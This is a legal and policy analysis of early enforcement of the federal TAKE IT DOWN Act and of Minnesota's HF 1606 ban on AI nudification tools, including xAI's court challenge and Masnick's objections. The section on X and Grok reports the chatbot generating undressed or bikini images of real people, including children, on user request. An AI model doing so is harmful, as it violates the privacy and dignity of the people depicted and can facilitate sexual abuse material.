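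The criminal cases so far look like what Congress intended. Strahler used AI-made nudes to harass at least six women and admitted making sexual deepfakes from photos of children in his neighborhood. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026), an update from the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), which lobbied for the law. The seized sites distributed AI-made sexual images of people without their consent. These cases are good evidence against Masnick's March 2025 claim that the bill would serve "no one except those who want to silence opposition".

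The removal duty has much less of a record. The FTC sent its reminders to X, Meta and TikTok, the three companies that Robertson expected to escape, along with Alphabet, Apple, Reddit, Discord and others. That's mildly encouraging, but sending a reminder takes the agency almost no effort.

The FTC sent its warnings to companies that few people would want to defend. Masnick himself wrote on Techdirt in July 2026 that people should shun such companies' tools. In the FTC's published letter template, Christopher Mufarrige, its consumer-protection director, wrote that staff had "reason to believe" each recipient was a covered platform with no removal process. He added that this was not a formal determination and asked each company to contact the agency within 48 hours.

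Mufarrige's legal theory isn't obviously right, because a nudification tool that simply returns a picture to the customer isn't a forum for user posts. The FTC would probably have to show that the company regularly publishes, hosts or makes available NCII. The phrase "makes available" might cover such a tool, but a company could contest that.

No FTC lawsuit or penalty under the Act had become public by early December 2026, so there was no public evidence of a campaign against disfavored platforms. The agency may have investigations under way, since these are usually confidential, and six and a half months is a short time to build a case. If the FTC sued a platform, the platform could argue that the removal duty is unconstitutional. A platform could also sue first, as Musk's company xAI did over Minnesota's ban on nudification tools.

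### X and Grok

Around the start of 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok edited pictures of real people, including children, to put them in bikinis or otherwise strip them when users on X asked. Musk at first treated it as a joke. Masnick recalled on Techdirt that Musk had Grok put Musk's own head on a bikini picture and replied "perfect". Musk later said that people who misused the tool would "suffer consequences".

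Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America urged regulators to open public investigations. He noted that authorities in India, Canada, the UK and elsewhere in Europe had already begun to act (Winters, 2026). NCOSE, a supporter of the Act, also asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate X.

On March 30, CyberScoop asked Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, how the removal rules might apply. Meador said the law didn't allow the agency to act until formal complaints began in May. He hoped platforms would remove whatever victims reported and that the FTC would "never have to enforce it".

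The removal duty was not yet in force, as Meador said, but the FTC already had a general power over unfair business practices and had used it against NCII before. Mufarrige's letters cite a 2018 case in which the agency alleged that Emp Media had broken the law by disclosing people's intimate images without consent. Emp Media ran a revenge-porn site, so a case against X would have been harder, but the FTC could still have opened an investigation in January. It also doesn't have to wait for victims to complain. Mufarrige issued his warnings one day after the duty took effect, based on information that staff had reviewed.

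An FTC that applied the Act fairly would have had trouble using it against many of the Grok pictures that caused the scandal. Pfefferkorn notes that images of people in bikinis or lingerie don't meet the Act's definition of intimate imagery, although she expects people to send removal requests for them anyway. But CyberScoop reported in April that people were still using Grok to make and host nonconsensual deepfakes of real people, and some of those may well meet the definition.

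Since May, the FTC's only publicly known step toward X under the Act is the reminder it also sent to 14 other companies. Robertson predicted this, but one would also expect it from an agency that hasn't publicly taken any platform to court under a new law. Favoritism would be much more likely if evidence showed that X had ignored a substantial number of valid requests and that the FTC knew and did nothing. It would be more likely still if the agency also punished a less favored platform for the same thing.

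Elsewhere, X and xAI have faced several civil and criminal investigations, according to CyberScoop, and people have sued over the images. Police have also arrested people for using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, in some cases after reports from X.

### Counting false reports

Masnick's main prediction, that people will use removal requests against lawful speech, is the hardest one to check. The FTC's complaint site won't help much, because the agency invites complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no process for receiving them, but not about platforms that remove lawful posts. People whose lawful pictures disappear may not even know why. A lack of reported abuse would therefore be weak evidence that abuse is rare.

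On the day the duty took effect, Pfefferkorn asked platforms to cover the Act in the transparency reports many already publish once or twice a year. She wanted to know how many requests they receive, how many they reject, how long removal takes and how often they restore removed content. She also asked which companies file requests on other people's behalf, a business she expects to grow. The Act doesn't require platforms to disclose any of this. Pfefferkorn accepted that reports for the first half of 2026 might come too soon to include these figures, but thought it reasonable to ask for them by the end of the year.

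Pfefferkorn is less certain than Masnick about what the figures would show. She calls the law "a recipe for rampant abuse", but also thinks it could do a lot of good. Victims have said they fear that an employer or a new partner will search for their name and find the pictures, and a duty to remove copies could ease that fear. But AI can produce new variants faster than a victim can report them. She thinks the process may help victims, be wildly abused, or both.

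Some of her proposed figures would be more useful than others. A platform that removes 99% of what people report might be approving every request without looking, or it might be receiving mostly honest requests. The number of pictures it later restores is more informative, but only if the platform tells users about removals and lets them appeal. Outside researchers would learn even more by reading a random sample of requests, as they did for copyright notices in 2016. Platforms can't put victims' names and intimate pictures in a public archive, so they would have to give researchers confidential access or remove the identifying details first.

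## Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools and the kind of law Masnick would accept

Minnesota's HF 1606, which Governor Tim Walz signed on May 7, 2026, makes a company liable for offering a nudification tool, even if nobody publishes the resulting picture. Legislators took up the issue after a case involving fake nudes of more than 80 women. The Take It Down Act, by contrast, targets publishers and platforms.

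### What HF 1606 bans

The enacted text, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part that an original picture of an identifiable person did not show. The image must also be so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person.

The law bars anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users nudify pictures with it or nudifying pictures for them. It also bans advertising such a service. The only exemption is for tools that require "technical skill", meaning that a human must use substantial skill and judgment to shape the result. The ban would cover a one-click app, but probably not someone who paints a fake nude by hand in an image editor. A skilled harasser can therefore still make the same picture, but the exemption makes some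 sense because one-click tools let people with no skill make one.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person pictured can also sue for up to three times their actual damages, plus punitive damages and legal fees. HF 1606 has no criminal penalties.

### Masnick's objection

In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, published two days before the law took effect, Masnick (2026) condemned the tools and xAI's conduct. But he called the law "ridiculously overbroad" and thought it would let Musk pose as a First Amendment martyr. He also complained that press coverage had treated it as a law about child sexual abuse material, though nothing in it is limited to images of minors. He thought a law aimed narrowly at AI-made child sexual abuse material might have survived.

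Masnick's main complaint is that HF 1606 applies even when the person in the picture agrees. He pointed out in his August 3 post, *Judge To xAI* (Masnick, 2026), that the law could cover people editing photos of themselves. In a third post, *Judge* (Masnick, 2026), he used an example from Kathryn Tewson, whom he describes as a legal expert. In the example, Tewson uploads a picture of herself in a sundress and asks Grok to put her in a bikini.

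That reading of the law is plausible. HF 1606 takes its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's criminal sexual conduct code, which lists the inner thigh along with the genital area, groin, buttocks and breast. A realistic bikini picture would show inner thighs that the sundress covered. Tewson would be unlikely to sue over an image she requested, but the attorney general could seek a penalty, and nothing in the text makes her consent a defense.

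No sensible attorney general would bring that case, but a company can't easily tell Tewson's upload from a stalker's upload of the same photo. A cautious company would refuse both, so harmless edits could disappear even if the state never sued anyone.

Masnick also relayed a theory that the drafters deliberately wrote a bad law to provoke Musk into suing. He offered little evidence for it beyond Democrats mocking Musk on X afterward. Legislators approved the bill 197 to 1 across the two chambers, which makes a partisan trap less likely.

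### The Casillas model

Masnick's model for a better law is an existing Minnesota law that makes it a crime to share private sexual images without consent. The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld it in *State v Casillas* (2020), after the court of appeals had struck it down as overbroad. Michael Casillas had used a former girlfriend's login to take a photograph and a video from her cloud account. He sent the video to 44 people and posted it online. A trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison.

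The justices rejected the state's argument that the law restricted only speech that the First Amendment doesn't protect. They imagined a man who sends a woman a nude photo of himself after a date and asks her not to share it, but she does. The photo isn't obscene, doesn't show a child and doesn't help anyone commit another crime, so the First Amendment protects it. The justices also refused to create a new category of unprotected speech for invasions of privacy.

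They upheld the law under strict scrutiny instead. Victims had suffered trauma and lost jobs, and some had killed themselves, so the state had a compelling interest. The justices then gave five reasons why the law was narrow enough, and HF 1606 compares poorly on most of them:

| What the court relied on | The older law | HF 1606 |
|---|---|---|
| Precise definition | Defined sexual acts or intimate parts, an identifiable person and a reasonable expectation of privacy | An identifiable person and a realistic result, but a broad list of body parts |
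| Intent | The defendant must share the image intentionally | No stated requirement that the company knew or intended anything |
| Listed exemptions | Seven, including medical treatment, science, education and matters of public interest | One, for tools that require technical skill |
| Lack of consent | Required | Not required |
| Private speech only | Yes | No exception for public matters |

Masnick wrote that the legislature had ignored "*basically every one*" of these conditions. That's a little unfair on the first condition, since HF 1606 has a fairly detailed definition with a realism test that excludes cartoons. The problem with the definition is its list of body parts, which legislators could shorten without changing anything else.

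The missing intent requirement is harder to defend. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar interviewed in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, called the law "basically strict liability", since a company can be liable even if it tried to prevent the misuse. If a filter blocked 99.9% of a million attempts to nudify pictures, the 1,000 that got through would expose the company to penalties of up to $500 million. The state could ask for far less, and a court might decide that a company with a good filter did not "allow" the misuse. But the separate ban on nudifying pictures for users doesn't contain the word "allow", and it fits what Grok does fairly closely.

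Exemptions for matters of public concern are less important for fakes than for real photographs, since a fabricated picture can't prove that a politician lied. Still, xAI's lawyers listed medical and religious illustrations and political parody among the images the law could cover.

Consent is the most serious omission, and Kosseff also called it probably the most important. The justices in Casillas thought consent was easy to get and wrote, "Simply ask permission." That advice suits someone sharing a picture of a former partner better than a company that has never dealt with the person in the photo.

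HF 1606 also applies to pictures that the user never shows anyone. The harms in Casillas came mostly from employers, friends and strangers seeing the images, so Minnesota needs another reason for banning pictures that stay private. Its best argument is that a fake, once made, can spread faster than anyone can remove it.

Masnick reads a little too much into Casillas. He introduces the court's list as "all the factors necessary to pass strict scrutiny", but the justices explained why one law survived and did not hold that every law needs all five features. That law banned sharing images, not offering tools. A state court's view of the First Amendment also doesn't bind the federal courts now hearing xAI's case.

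Two footnotes in the decision help Masnick, though. The justices wrote that the First Amendment limits civil and criminal penalties equally, and quoted a Vermont ruling that steep civil damages can chill speech even more than prosecution. So leaving out prison terms does little to protect Minnesota's law from a First Amendment challenge. The justices were also reassured that 46 other states had similar laws on sharing images, while HF 1606 was the first law of its kind.

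Masnick directs this list at Minnesota. Applied to the federal removal duty, it gives a mixed result, though that comparison is not his. The duty does better than HF 1606 on definition and consent, and also on knowledge, because a platform has to act only after a report. But it lacks the older Minnesota law's exemptions, and it relies on the requester's signed statement about consent, whereas the older law requires a prosecutor to prove the lack of consent in court.

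### What a narrower ban would involve

Masnick believes Minnesota could have passed "a legitimate version of this law". Going by the Casillas list, that version would cover only edits made without consent, require some knowledge on the company's part, and exempt medicine, art and news.

Texas has a similar law from 2025. It makes the owner of a site or app liable if the owner knew that the person pictured hadn't consented, or failed to take the image down promptly after learning of it, according to Levy and Ortutay (2026, *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*). Tewson's bikini picture would be legal under that law.

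Under the Texas approach, a company can avoid knowing about consent by never asking, or by having users tick a box. The obvious way to inform the company is to complain, which brings back notice and takedown and the false reports that Masnick has warned about since 2024. His objections to the two laws conflict here, because a company that is liable without knowing about the abuse will block lawful edits, while a law that requires knowledge depends on reports that may be false.

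A ban limited to companies that market their tools as a way to undress people would avoid much of this, because the marketing shows what the company intends. But it would probably not cover a general-purpose tool like Grok.

### Minnesota's reply

Minnesota Attorney General Keith Ellison set out the state's first defense in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026). His best argument is that xAI challenged the whole law before anyone had enforced it. To win such a challenge, a company must show that the law has a substantial number of unconstitutional applications compared with its legitimate ones. Ellison noted that xAI described harmless uses of its image tool but gave no evidence of how common they were.

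This is a good answer to Masnick's examples. Tewson's picture shows that the law goes too far in some cases, but a court could protect her in a later case without striking down the rest of the law. Abuse appears to be common. A study that RAINN gave legislators covered the first 11 days of an AI editing tool on a social media site and found about 3 million photorealistic sexualized images, roughly 65% of those created. About 23,000 showed children. The figures don't settle the comparison, since "sexualized" isn't the law's test and the total may include images of people who had consented.

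It's also uncertain which test matters more. The justices in Casillas said the relationship between the two is unclear. Under strict scrutiny, a court considers whether a less restrictive law would achieve the same goal, so the missing consent requirement weakens Minnesota's case however rare Tewson's situation is.

Ellison also argued that the realism requirement implicitly exempts parody, because nobody would mistake a parody for fact. That applies to an absurd picture of a politician, but less clearly to a lifelike satirical nude, and the argument doesn't help people who edit their own photos.

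Ellison's claim that the law regulates conduct is weaker. He compared the law to restrictions on computer code for 3D-printed guns, and said that xAI's users had speech rights at stake but xAI did not. But HF 1606 defines the banned feature by what the resulting picture shows, which makes the ban hard to separate from content. Kosseff thinks that companies have First Amendment rights in expressive technology, and that courts may also have to consider the people who write prompts and those who receive the images. He expects these questions to take years to resolve.

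Ellison's brief also cites Casillas to support the claim that non-consensual sexual images are "constitutionally unprotected", but the justices in that case rejected this argument when Ellison's own office made it in 2020. They upheld the older law because it was narrow, as Masnick argues.

The politicians who defend the law mostly talk about the harm. Ellison said there were worthy debates to have about AI policy, but "This is not one of them." *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) reports that State Representative Jessica Hanson, the bill's chief author, promised that Minnesota would keep working to protect victims however the case ends, and attacked the Trump administration for supporting xAI. Neither statement explains why the law should cover consensual edits.

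The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill in February. On July 31 it said that the final version failed to balance free speech against remedies for victims, and that the First Amendment protects creating nudification technology. It had hoped for remedies like those for defamation. Masnick mocked the group for reversing course once Musk sued, and thought it should have recognized the problems sooner. The group says it had been trying to shape the bill and didn't like the result, which makes the reversal less embarrassing than Masnick suggests.

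### The lawsuit

xAI sued on July 27 and asked for an emergency order two days later. It accepted that Minnesota has an interest in stopping people from distributing AI nudes without consent, but objected that the law covers consensual images and has no safe harbor for companies that try to prevent abuse. The Justice Department, which enforces the criminal half of the Take It Down Act, backed xAI. The ACLU of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, also thought the law went too far, so the department's support may not be simply a favor to Musk.

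Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary order on July 31, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On September 4 he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have paused the law during the case, because xAI had been slow and hadn't shown irreparable harm, and because the balance of harms tipped "steeply" toward the state. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026), from the Minnesota Attorney General's Office, quotes him as writing that xAI would have acted sooner if it had really feared irreparable harm.

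None of this answers Masnick's argument, because Frank left the First Amendment question for later and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's case tracker, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. In his September post, Masnick called three months "a perfectly ordinary amount of time" to prepare such a case. He objected that Frank relied on a Supreme Court case in which voters had waited six years to challenge an election map.

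Masnick is right that a six-year delay is very different from a three-month one. But Ellison had a closer comparison in Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, which became law on May 26 and was due to take effect on the same day as HF 1606. Its challengers had all sued by June 3, and the court ruled on July 27. xAI could probably have done the same. Masnick also noticed in August that xAI had threatened to restrict Grok's image editing if the law took effect, but then announced no changes. That makes Frank's doubts about urgent harm more reasonable, though it doesn't make the law any narrower.

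xAI appealed the same day. On October 2, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, blocked enforcement while the appeal continues. The order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to a CBS Minnesota report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

The order mildly supports Masnick's September prediction that a higher court would eventually find the law unconstitutional. Judges normally consider a challenger's chance of winning before they block a law, so the appeals judges may have found xAI's First Amendment argument persuasive. But they may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay, which xAI disputed on appeal, or about the harm of facing such large penalties in the meantime. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported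 that the order puts the law on hold only "for now".

The appeal was still pending in early November, when Kosseff (2026) wrote in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that it might settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable. A ruling that they must know about the abuse would support Masnick's position on intent, but it could still leave open whether Minnesota may ban a tool that people also use on pictures of themselves.
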